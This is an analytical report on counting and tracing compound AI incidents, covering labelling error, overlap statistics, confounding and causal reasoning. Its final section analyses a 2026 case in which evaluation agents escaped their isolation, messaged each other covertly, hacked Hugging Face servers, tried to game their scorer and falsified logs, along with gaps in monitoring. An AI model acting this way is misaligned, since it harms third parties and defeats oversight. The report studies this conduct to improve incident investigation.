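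Several models agreed with the final labels on severity, domain and cause at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. MIT then tested five clarifications to the instructions, separately and together. With all five, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every kind of label. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

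This comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. The final labels came from the reviewers' answers, so each reviewer would tend to agree with them more than with the other reviewer. A model could also agree with the labels more than the reviewers agree with each other, without being better than either person. A fairer test would measure the model's agreement with one reviewer at a time.

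The sample of ten incidents is also very small. Changing one label moves the agreement on domains by 10 percentage points, and MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. If two reviewers chose the same domain for seven of the ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would run from about 35% to 93%. The severity figure uses 100 scores, but these carry less information than 100 independent scores because they all come from the same ten incidents.

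A sample of ten incidents can reveal large failures, such as the models' poor results on EU risk levels. It can't provide an error rate for the whole database, especially since MIT used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to measure the improvement. MIT plans a larger study that will set some incidents aside for testing.

The pilot also didn't test how well reviewers or models can recognise a compound incident, because they had to choose a single domain. If one reviewer had put the bank's troubles under privacy and the other under malicious actors, their answers would have counted as a disagreement, although both would have been right.

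MIT suggests that models could instead score how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident. The bank's incident might then score 0.9 for privacy, 0.8 for malicious actors and 0.3 for misinformation. This would keep information that the tracker now discards, but the share of compound incidents would depend on the score analysts required to count a domain. The bank's incident would have two domains at a threshold of 0.5 and three at 0.25. Publishing the share at several thresholds would show how much this choice matters.

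### How labelling errors create compound incidents

If every incident in a database belonged to exactly one domain, but labellers wrongly added a second domain to 10% of them, then 10% of the incidents would look compound.

Such errors matter most when real compound incidents are rare. Let *c* be the true share of compound incidents, *m* the share of those that labellers miss, and *a* the share of single-domain incidents to which they wrongly add a domain. Then

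apparent share = *c* (1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*) *a*

Suppose 5% of incidents are compound. If labellers miss 30% of those and wrongly add a domain to 10% of the rest, they will label 13% of all incidents as compound (3.5% correctly and 9.5% wrongly), so only about a quarter of the incidents labelled compound will be.

An analyst who knew both error rates could calculate the true 5% from the 13%, but small errors in those rates would change the result a lot. The estimate would be 8% if the analyst believed that labellers wrongly added a domain to 8% of single-domain incidents, and less than 2% if the analyst believed they did so in 12%. The analyst would need to check hundreds of incidents to estimate the error rates this precisely.

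Labellers who decide about each domain separately can add false domains to an incident even when they seem very accurate. Suppose an incident has one true domain, and each of the six others has a 2% chance of being added by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 11% of such incidents will get at least one extra domain. Severity scores can produce more errors because there are more categories to score. If an incident has serious harm in one category and an independent 5% chance of a wrongly high score in each of the other nine, it has a 37% chance of seeming to have serious harm in more than one.

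RiskNet's error rate is higher than in these examples. The model that labelled the whole database got 15.6% of its domain decisions wrong in testing, or about 1.1 per incident. Some of these errors would make an incident look compound, and others would hide a second domain. Zhang and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, so even a published share of compound incidents across all 54,386 would be hard to interpret.

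Labelling errors are also unlikely to be random, because some definitions overlap. On the AI Incident Database website, the subdomain for fraud and manipulation includes making humiliating or sexual images, and the one for toxic content includes child sexual abuse material. Fake nude images of schoolgirls fit both, so labellers could repeatedly record one harm as two, under both malicious actors and toxicity. An analyst might mistake the repeated pair for evidence of how harms combine.

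An incident can also receive labels for harm that may never have happened. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers assumed the decision was wrong. This approach makes sense for studying risk, but it can overstate the number of actual harms.

Allmendinger and colleagues have stricter rules that would help. Their labellers may record only harm that a source reports as having occurred, and must copy the words that support each label. On 100 incidents, their main model agreed with a human labeller at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (kappa also corrects for chance). This is encouraging, but the score mostly reflects questions that take a single label, which are easier than deciding how many domains apply.

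Similar rules could produce a usable estimate for a single database. Two people would independently label a random sample of incidents, adding a second domain only if they could quote a passage describing a separate harm. If about 10% of incidents were compound, a sample of 384 would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, not counting labelling errors. At 15 minutes per incident, each person would need about 96 hours.

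## When is co-occurrence evidence that one harm caused another?

Even an exact count of compound incidents would not show how often one harm causes another. If privacy harm and fraud appear in the same records more often than expected by chance, leaks may be causing fraud, but fraud may also be causing leaks, or something else may be causing both. Journalists may also favour stories that involve two harms, and labellers may give a single event two names. Co-occurrence is good evidence of a cascade only when researchers have ruled out these other explanations, and public databases rarely contain enough information to do that.

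### Three measures of overlap

Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, with privacy harm in 200, fraud in 150 and both in 60.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy harm | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No privacy harm | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

If the two harms were unrelated, we would expect fraud in 15% of the privacy incidents, the same rate as in the whole database. That would be 30 incidents with both harms, half the actual number.

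*Lift* is the actual overlap divided by the overlap that chance predicts, so here it is 60/30 = 2. Medical researchers use the same ratio to study which diseases occur together. According to *Network-based analysis of comorbidities risk during an infection*, the ratio exaggerates links between rare conditions and understates links between common ones. For example, if two harms each occur in 10 of 1,000 incidents, chance predicts an overlap of 0.1, and a single incident with both gives a lift of 10. If each harm occurs in 800 of the 1,000 incidents, lift can't exceed 1.25, even if the two always occur together.

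The *Jaccard index* here is 0.21, because 60 of the 290 incidents that involve at least one of the two harms involve both. The index doesn't account for how much overlap chance would produce. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) argue in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* that this makes it impossible to interpret. They reached very different conclusions when they reanalysed published data with a measure that avoids the problem.

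Suppose a second database records harm to users in 35% of its incidents and harm to vulnerable people in 34%. The index for those two groups would be about 0.21 even if the two kinds of harm were unrelated. The index for privacy harm and fraud in the first database is also 0.21, but those harms overlap twice as much as they would by chance.

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of fraud with and without privacy harm:

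odds ratio = (60 / 140) / (90 / 710) ≈ 3.4

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Unlike lift, the odds ratio has no ceiling when both harms are common. But it depends on the 710 incidents with neither harm, and their number depends on what else the database collects. If the editors added 1,000 self-driving car crashes, the odds ratio would rise to 8.1 and lift would rise to 4, although nothing about leaks or fraud had changed. The Jaccard index would stay at 0.21 because it ignores incidents with neither harm.

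None of these measures shows which harm came first. Swapping "privacy" and "fraud" in the table leaves all of them unchanged.

### A common cause can explain all the overlap

Now suppose investigators go back through the 1,000 incidents and note whether criminals used a particular data-harvesting tool, which collects personal details and can also write scam messages.

| | Incidents | Privacy harm | Fraud | Both | Both, if unrelated |
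|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used | 200 | 120 | 90 | 54 | 54 |
| Tool not used | 800 | 80 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 | 30 |

Within each group, the two harms occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. They appear related in the whole database only because the tool makes both more common. Epidemiologists call this distortion *confounding*.

Fraud occurs in 30% of the 200 privacy incidents and about 11% of the others. A regulator who concluded that the privacy harms cause fraud would expect to prevent about 38 frauds by preventing all 200 privacy harms. If the tool is the common cause, preventing the privacy harms would prevent no fraud, but removing the tool would prevent about 75 frauds, because the fraud rate in the 200 incidents involving the tool would fall from 45% to 7.5%.

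The same numbers could also come from a cascade. Suppose the 200 incidents were instead those in which personal data went on sale in a criminal market. A leak makes a sale more likely, and a sale makes fraud more likely. Among incidents where data went on sale, fraud would be equally common with or without a leak, so splitting the incidents this way would hide a real cascade. Analysts should therefore split incidents by conditions that existed before either harm, not by steps between the two. The counts alone don't show whether a condition came before both harms or between them.

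Analysts often don't know what common cause to look for. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how strong an unknown one would have to be. The calculation starts from the risk ratio (RR), which here is 30% divided by 11.25%, or 2.67:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.67 + √(2.67 × 1.67) ≈ 4.8

To explain the whole association, a common cause with equally strong links to both harms would have to make each at least 4.8 times as likely. The harvesting tool makes each six times as likely. A factor of five would be surprising for many causes, but perhaps not for software built to steal data and defraud people.

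Growth in the use of AI affects almost every trend, so it could make two unrelated harms both increase every year. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the US sought support. Such conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which people sought this support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates that extend OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but they show how a harm can become more frequent while each use becomes safer.

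Public attention can have a similar effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that more attention to AI leads to more incident reports, which creates a false correlation between incidents and use. So when reports of two harms rise in the same year, that is weak evidence that either harm affects the other.

### Reporting can create overlap or hide it

If two independent harms each occur in 1,000 of 10,000 events, 100 events will have both harms and 1,800 will have only one. About 5% of the 1,900 events with at least one harm are therefore compound. If reporters cover half of the compound events but a tenth of the single-harm events, the database will contain 50 compound events and 180 single-harm events, so 22% of its records will be compound.

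This can happen even if reporters have no preference for double cases. Suppose each harm has an independent 10% chance of attracting a reporter, who then uncovers every harm in the case. A double case has two chances to attract one, so 19% of double cases reach the database, and nearly 10% of the database's records are compound.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. Small differences at each step compound. An incident with an 80% chance of passing each step has a 26% chance of being in the database, while one with a 50% chance has less than a 2% chance.

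Harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear in databases that define an incident as a single event, as Li and colleagues note.

Restricting a database to harmful events can also cause the opposite error. Among the 1,900 events with some harm, those without privacy harm must all involve fraud, or they would not be included. Fraud therefore occurs in 100% of them but in only 10% of the events with privacy harm. Someone who saw only the 1,900 events could conclude that privacy harm prevents fraud. This is *Berkson's paradox*, which Berkson described in a 1946 paper on hospital patients.

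Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, give a medical example with made-up data on gout and rheumatoid arthritis. They assume the two diseases are unrelated, and a sample of 10,000 patients gives the correct risk ratio of 1.0. But among the 1,427 who attended a rheumatology clinic, the ratio is 0.11, as if gout protected people from rheumatoid arthritis. Either disease can bring a patient to the clinic, so the clinic sample includes too few patients with neither.

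*Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* (Laanani, Viallon and colleagues, 2023) discusses a real example of this kind of mistake. An often-cited study of death certificates found that, among people who had died, those with Parkinson's disease were ten times less likely to have died by suicide. But studies that followed living patients found that their risk of suicide was two to five times higher than normal.

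Laanani and colleagues measured two sources of error in French data on cancer and suicide. Restricting the data to deaths changed the estimated association by a factor of 1.7 to 9.3, depending on the type of cancer. Relying on what doctors wrote on death certificates changed it more, by a factor of 4.7 to 64. Doctors list only the conditions that contributed to a death, and they may not know the patient's full history. News reports have a similar weakness, since an article about a fraud may not mention the leak that came before it.

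In AI databases, the selection of incidents can raise or lower lift. The 230 reported events in the example include 140 with privacy harm and 140 with fraud, so about 85 would have both if the harms were independent. Only 50 do, which gives a lift of 0.59. But a general database also contains incidents with neither harm. If it has 770 of these, only about 20 of its 1,000 records would have both harms by chance, and the same 50 cases give a lift of 2.6. Two unrelated harms can therefore seem more closely linked than privacy harm and fraud did in the original table.

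In the original table, 6% of incidents involve both harms. If another 1,000 incidents went unreported and we knew nothing about them, the true share could be anywhere from 3%, if none of them involved both harms, to 53%, if all of them did. Studying why some incidents go unreported would narrow that range more than collecting further news reports of the same kind.

### Double labels and reverse causation

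Overlapping categories can also create an association. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses a taxonomy from the AIAAIC, another public incident database, in which the types of harm are deliberately not mutually exclusive. Suppose that 30 of the 60 incidents with both harms are identity thefts in which the only privacy harm is the thief's use of the victim's name to commit the fraud. Removing the privacy label from those 30 leaves 170 incidents with privacy harm, 150 with fraud and 30 with both, which lowers the lift from 2 to about 1.2.

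Stricter definitions would help, though Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether categories can be mutually exclusive and cover everything without becoming too broad to be useful. A simpler check is to recalculate the overlap after removing pairs of labels that describe the same act.

Causation may also run in the opposite direction, from fraud to privacy harm. A fraudster might use a cloned voice to pose as a bank's IT manager, persuade an employee to reveal a password, and then copy the customer database. This is still a cascade. Better security for the chatbot would not have prevented it, but a rule against giving passwords over the phone might have.

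### Stronger evidence of a cascade

A cause has to come before its effect, so analysts can start by checking when each harm happened. That order may differ from the order in which people learned of the harms. For example, a bank may discover a leak only because its customers complain about fraud, and newspapers will then report the fraud first. Even the correct order doesn't show that the first harm caused the second, because a single harvesting tool could cause both by collecting data in March and sending scam messages in May.

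Evidence of a mechanism helps to show whether one harm caused another. If fraudsters quote purchases that appear only in a leaked file, the leak probably helped them. If they use only names and phone numbers, they could have got those details elsewhere. An analyst with hundreds of cases could count how many frauds used details from an earlier leak.

A comparison group shows how much fraud would have happened without the leak. The bank in the first example could compare the 40,000 customers in the leaked file with similar customers who were not in it. The groups need to be similar because people who use the bank's chatbot may also shop online more and encounter more fraudsters there.

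Alternatively, the bank could start with customers who lost money, choose similar customers who didn't, and check how many in each group were in the file. This over-represents fraud victims, but as Weiskopf and colleagues explain, selecting people by only one of the two conditions doesn't change the odds ratio. Berkson's paradox arises when both conditions affect who gets into the sample.

Researchers can sometimes use a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event affects some people and not others. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) studied Apple's April 2021 decision to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By March 2022, only 17% of users had agreed. The change didn't apply to Android phones, so the researchers compared US neighbourhoods with different shares of iPhone users.

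After Apple changed its policy, a 10-percentage-point higher share of iPhone users led to 6.1% fewer complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Suppose two neighbourhoods each had 100 complaints a month before the change, and the share of iPhone users was 10 percentage points higher in one of them. If complaints rose to 110 in the neighbourhood with fewer iPhone users, the estimate implies they would rise to only about 103 in the other. Because complaints would rise in both, a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if Apple's policy had increased fraud.

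Several details support a causal explanation:

- Complaints had followed similar trends in both kinds of neighbourhood before the change.
- The reduction was concentrated in frauds that require personal data, such as identity theft, while complaints about mortgages and student loans changed little.
- Criminal forums discussed data-related topics less, compared with topics such as drugs and weapons, and prices for stolen financial data rose.
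- An opposite change had the opposite effect. In 2017, the US repealed broadband privacy rules that had not yet taken effect, and fraud then increased in areas where internet providers had poor data practices.

The study assumes that complaints would have kept following similar trends without Apple's policy, and Bian and colleagues don't consider the evidence from criminal markets definitive. The study also concerns routine tracking by apps, so the 6.1% can't be applied to a chatbot that leaks bank records. But it is much better evidence than co-occurrence that making less personal data available can reduce fraud.

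Companies and regulators can also create useful evidence by intervening. If leaks cause fraud, preventing leaks should reduce fraud. If a harvesting tool causes both leaks and fraud, preventing leaks will have little effect on fraud, but shutting down the tool should reduce both. Such tests need a comparison group too, because companies often act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.

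### What current databases allow

| Type of evidence | What public AI incident databases offer |
|---|---|
| Order of events | Usually a date for the incident, without separate dates for each harm |
| Mechanism | Whatever the news reports describe |
| Comparison group | None, because they leave out uses of AI that caused no harm |
| Natural experiments and interventions | Possible in principle, but with too few incidents to detect small effects |

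The dates are often too imprecise to put harms in order. Jiao and colleagues, for example, analysed trends in harm to children by year. When several failures contributed to an incident, they recorded only the one closest to the harm, so their data omit the earlier steps that a study of cascades would need. The timing label in MIT's tracker and RiskNet records only whether a risk arose before or after an AI system's deployment.

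The tracker has some information on how harms came about. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version with 1,498 incidents and separate severity scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each category. An indirect harm is one that came about through something else. Analysts could therefore search for incidents with direct harm in one category and indirect harm in another, such as a leak that directly harms privacy and indirectly costs people money. This search would find possible cascades, but it wouldn't prove that one harm caused the other, because the scores don't identify what led to the indirect harm.

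The lack of a comparison group is harder to fix. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure, but couldn't reach a conclusion for either. Attackers don't announce their targets, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends getting records from the organisations that use AI, including records of failures caught before they caused harm. A bank's records, for example, could include both customers who lost money to a scam and customers who hung up.

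Small numbers of incidents also limit what researchers can learn from natural experiments. Suppose a database records 170 frauds a year. A 6% reduction would mean about 10 fewer, but chance alone could easily change the number by 13 or more from one year to the next. Bian and colleagues could detect an effect of this size because they had far larger collections of complaints.

Mandatory reports may eventually contain better information. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template includes an incident's start, end and detection dates but doesn't define them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU's Code of Practice also called for developers to report the chain of events that led to a serious incident. But the authorities have no duty to publish or combine these reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so researchers may not have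 access to the most useful records.

### Using co-occurrence to decide what to investigate

Drug regulators have a similar problem and use co-occurrence anyway. They collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug safely. Analysts then calculate an odds ratio for each combination of drug and side effect, using the same formula as for privacy harm and fraud. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as irreplaceable for quickly detecting rare and unexpected side effects, but insufficient by itself to establish a risk.

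A common rule selects a combination of harms for further review if it has at least three reports and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio is entirely above 1. In the invented database, privacy harm and fraud would qualify, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.9. But the interval accounts only for random variation, so the pair could qualify even if the harvesting tool caused both harms and the leaks caused none of the fraud.

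The next step is therefore to review the individual reports. Cutroneo and colleagues criticise studies that skip this step and present the statistics as evidence of actual risk, which can cause unnecessary alarm. AI researchers could make the same mistake by ranking the "most dangerous combinations" of harms without reviewing the reports.

Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. The 24 subdomains in the MIT repository form 276 pairs. Even if no subdomains were related, about seven pairs would have a confidence interval entirely above 1 by chance. Analysts can reduce the number of false alarms by using a stricter threshold or by checking whether the same pairs appear linked in another database that uses different news sources.

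RiskNet already makes this kind of screening possible. Zhang and colleagues assigned 11.75% of either its labels or its incidents to fraud and related manipulation, and 5.92% to loss of privacy. If these are shares of its 54,386 incidents, about 380 would involve both harms if the two occurred independently. Anyone with the full data could compare that with the actual number, then read the reports to see how often a privacy leak came before the fraud.

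Co-occurrence can also help with planning when nobody knows the cause. In the invented database, 30% of incidents with privacy harm also involve fraud, compared with 11% of incidents without privacy harm. A bank that discovers a leak might reasonably assign more staff to watch for fraud, whether the leak will cause the fraud or a criminal tool causes both. This works only if the association doesn't result from how incidents are reported or labelled, so the bank should first check it against its own records.

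A low odds ratio is a poor reason to ignore a pair of harms, because selection can hide a real connection, as it did in the data on Parkinson's disease. Reviewers could spend most of their time on the pairs with the highest ratios and perhaps a fifth on randomly chosen incidents, which might reveal cascades that the screening missed.

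## How can the chain of causes in a single incident be traced?

The usual way to trace the causes of an incident is to ask of each earlier event whether the harm would have happened without it. This works for many incidents, but it gives odd results when something else would have led to the same harm. The causal chain in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has links of that kind, and investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of the incident.

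### The "but for" test

Lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened *but for* an earlier event. Suppose a fraudster phones one of the bank's customers, quotes three purchases that appear only in the leaked file, and persuades her to transfer €5,000. She had hung up on two vaguer calls that month. Without the leak she would probably have hung up on this one too, so the leak counts as a cause.

The "but for" test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the fraudster had bought two stolen files, one from the bank and one from a card company, and both listed the purchases. The call would have worked with either file, so by this test neither leak caused the loss. That can't be right, because the fraudster learned of the purchases from the stolen files.

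The test also fails when one cause acts before another can. Suppose one gang uses the bank's file to empty the account on Monday, while a second gang, which has the card company's file, was going to call on Tuesday. Without the bank's leak, the money would still have been gone by Tuesday night. The test therefore rules out the bank's leak as a cause, although the first gang used it to take all the money.

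Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, developed the standard repair, an account of *actual causation* (what caused one particular event). The analyst first writes down what each event depends on. For the two gangs:

- first theft = bank's file
- second theft = card company's file AND NOT first theft
- loss = first theft OR second theft

The analyst then removes the suspected cause, as before, but may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The second theft didn't actually happen. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the bank's leak, the customer keeps her money, so the bank's leak is a cause. The card company's leak is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing, whichever facts are held fixed. In the case of the fraudster with two files, Halpern's later version of the definition treats the two leaks together as the cause and each leak as part of it.

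The result depends on which events the model includes. An analyst who wrote only "loss = bank's file OR card company's file" would conclude that the two leaks were equally to blame, because that model omits who called first.

An actual cause may also be a poor target for prevention. Stopping the bank's leak would only have delayed the theft by a day. A court deciding who should pay needs to know whose data the thieves used, but a regulator deciding what to fix still needs to know whether the theft would have happened but for the leak.

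### Fault trees and types of cause

Engineers often work backwards from the harm with a *fault tree*. They put the harm at the top and, below it, the events that could have produced it. They join events with AND if all of them were necessary and with OR if any one was enough. The fraud needed a convincing script AND a customer who answered AND a bank that didn't freeze the transfer. The convincing script needed the bank's file OR the card company's file, so the tree shows that fixing one leak would not be enough. But an ordinary fault tree doesn't record the order of events, such as which gang called first, and it can't include feedback loops.

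Simon Mylius has used language models to propose causes for fault trees of AI incidents. This seems a good use for them, since a missing branch is hard to notice and a wrong suggestion only takes time to rule out. Someone still has to find evidence that each proposed cause was present in the incident. The tree should also include causes outside the AI model involved in the incident. CSET identified six mechanisms of harm in incident reports and warned that approaches focused on models alone could neglect failures of human oversight and harms from integrating AI.

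*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) divides the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, such as the data they trained it on. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a prompt injection. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's own mistakes, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools.

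### What reporting forms ask about causes

The OECD's reporting form distinguishes between an AI system that directly caused the harm and one that was a contributing factor. The bank's chatbot directly caused the leak but only contributed to the fraud, so a single answer for the whole incident would be wrong about one of the harms.

Under CSET's proposal, which Sidhu and colleagues summarise, mandatory reports would include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Most of this is information from which someone else could work out the causes.

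The European Commission's system relies more on the company's own judgement. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice calls for an analysis of root causes as well as the chain of events.

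A company can usually explain its own system sooner than an outsider can, but it also has the most to lose from the explanation. Asking the company for both its conclusion and the raw material would let someone check the conclusion. Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures that marks each label as "known" or "potential", and forms could also do this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

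In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, running commands on 41 of its servers and copying private data, including four code repositories.

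Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

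The table shows the main links, with the risk domains they involve.

| Link | Domain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating and unauthorised messages, which made both more likely in July | System failure | Inferred |
| Agents with tasks they could not solve looked for other ways to pass | System failure | Inferred, with strong evidence |
| Agents shared discoveries, which others used in the attack | System failure | Documented |
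| Agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, or to learn how the scoring worked | From system failure to privacy and security | Attack documented, main motive disputed |
| OpenAI did not act fully on earlier warnings, so the agents could continue | System failure | Warnings documented, effect inferred |
| The attack exposed private data and passwords | Privacy and security | Documented |
| A lack of safeguards led to an attack that OpenAI should have foreseen | Both | Disputed in court |

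This was a cascade, since the system failure led to the privacy harm. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI concluded in its technical report that this did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. Both attacks came out of the same series of evaluations, so they are better described as effects of a common cause. The attack on OpenAI did help reveal the break-in, because it set off the alert on 19 July that led the company to identify its agents as the source a day later.

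### Training and unsolved tasks

OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning during training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication both became more common during one run that contributed to the main model. Some of the probing attempts had earned rewards. Training is therefore a likely system factor, but this rise doesn't show how the model would have behaved in July without those rewards.

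The evidence about unsolved tasks is stronger. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents' reasoning also supports a causal link. The agent that started the main board decided its task was impossible before it asked for help. But an unsolved task was only a contributing factor. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

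### Would the agents have found each other anyway?

In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which deleted the messages agents had been leaving there since May. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

According to METR, the agent that started the main board didn't know that a smaller one had already been active for about five hours. Without that agent's first message, the others might well have gathered on the smaller board. The message may therefore fail the "but for" test, like the leak that Monday's gang used. It was still an actual cause, because the attackers used the board that grew from it. For prevention, it is more useful to know that deleting one board was not enough, because agents replaced a deleted board within about a day of restarting.

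It is less certain that the agents needed a board at all. METR believes the group did things that even a long-running agent probably could not have done alone, but says this is hard to know without more experiments.

### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting it.

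Ezell and colleagues would call that belief a cognitive error. OpenAI agrees that the belief kept many agents working on the attack after they had the right answer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

METR used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. These counts are so close that they show little about which motive mattered more. When the model chose one main motive for each agent, about 60% were after the scorer and 30% after solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate.

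If METR is right, telling the agents how the scoring worked might have kept many of them away from Hugging Face. They would probably have cheated on the test instead, which would have ruined OpenAI's results but harmed nobody else.

### The missed warnings and the lawsuit

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were doing the same, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it. In its public summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report it wrote "could have".

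Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI halted its cyber evaluations in early July, fixed the flaw it had found, and restarted them even though its response leaders didn't understand why the message board mattered. An earlier halt would have helped only if it had led to a better diagnosis.

OpenAI also calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the one in June.

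OpenAI later ran a test that is the closest thing to an experiment. Giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce its tendency to break into computer systems during the same evaluation by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it has withdrawn the main model in the incident from research use. OpenAI had also deliberately left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. That is a reason to leave out safeguards that make a model refuse, but monitoring without intervening would not have affected the measurement.

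California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*) and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's technical report instead attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". A company spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

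Showing that a harm was foreseeable takes different evidence from showing what caused it. The warnings in May and June support the state's argument that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, but they don't show which safeguard would have prevented the attack. METR's findings can't show this either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective the safeguards were.

### The same incident with one label

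MIT's tracker allows one domain per incident. If a labeller chose "system failure", the record would show that agents pursued a goal their developer didn't intend, but not that another company lost private data. If the labeller chose "privacy and security", the incident would look much like any other data breach. A labeller could also choose "malicious actors", because that domain covers cyberattacks, although no person ordered this one.

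The tracker's causal labels would be just as hard to apply. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but OpenAI never intended it, so whether it happened "on purpose" depends on whether the label refers to the agents' intent or OpenAI's. The incident also happened both before and after deployment, because the main model was an unreleased research model but about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

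Similar categories may have slowed OpenAI's response. The company opened a security incident on 5 July and fixed a security flaw, but the agents' tendency to contact each other was also a problem with the models' behaviour. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit its safety or security categories, and is creating a joint procedure for the teams involved.

### Records that would settle the doubtful links

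METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. But many transcripts lacked some activity, and METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Investigators therefore need a copy of the logs that agents can't alter.

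Tracing an incident also requires enough people to read the transcripts. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that METR took some time to notice, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive.

Each doubtful link needs different evidence:

- **Motive:** People could classify a random sample of transcripts, using exact times to see what each agent had read before it joined the attack. A stronger test would repeat the evaluation in a secure environment and tell half the agents how the scoring really worked.
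- **Training:** OpenAI could compare saved versions of the model from before and after cheating became more common. METR wants investigations to ask whether misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs, and expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.
- **Warnings:** A log of the decision on 27 June could show what the responders knew about the messages in May and who had the authority to stop the evaluation. OpenAI could also run its monitor as it stood in June on the old logs, and count the false alarms as well as the correct ones.

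The "but for" test goes wrong when something else could have caused the later harm. A public database can't hold thousands of transcripts, but if it linked related harms, as proposed earlier, each link could also list these other possible causes.

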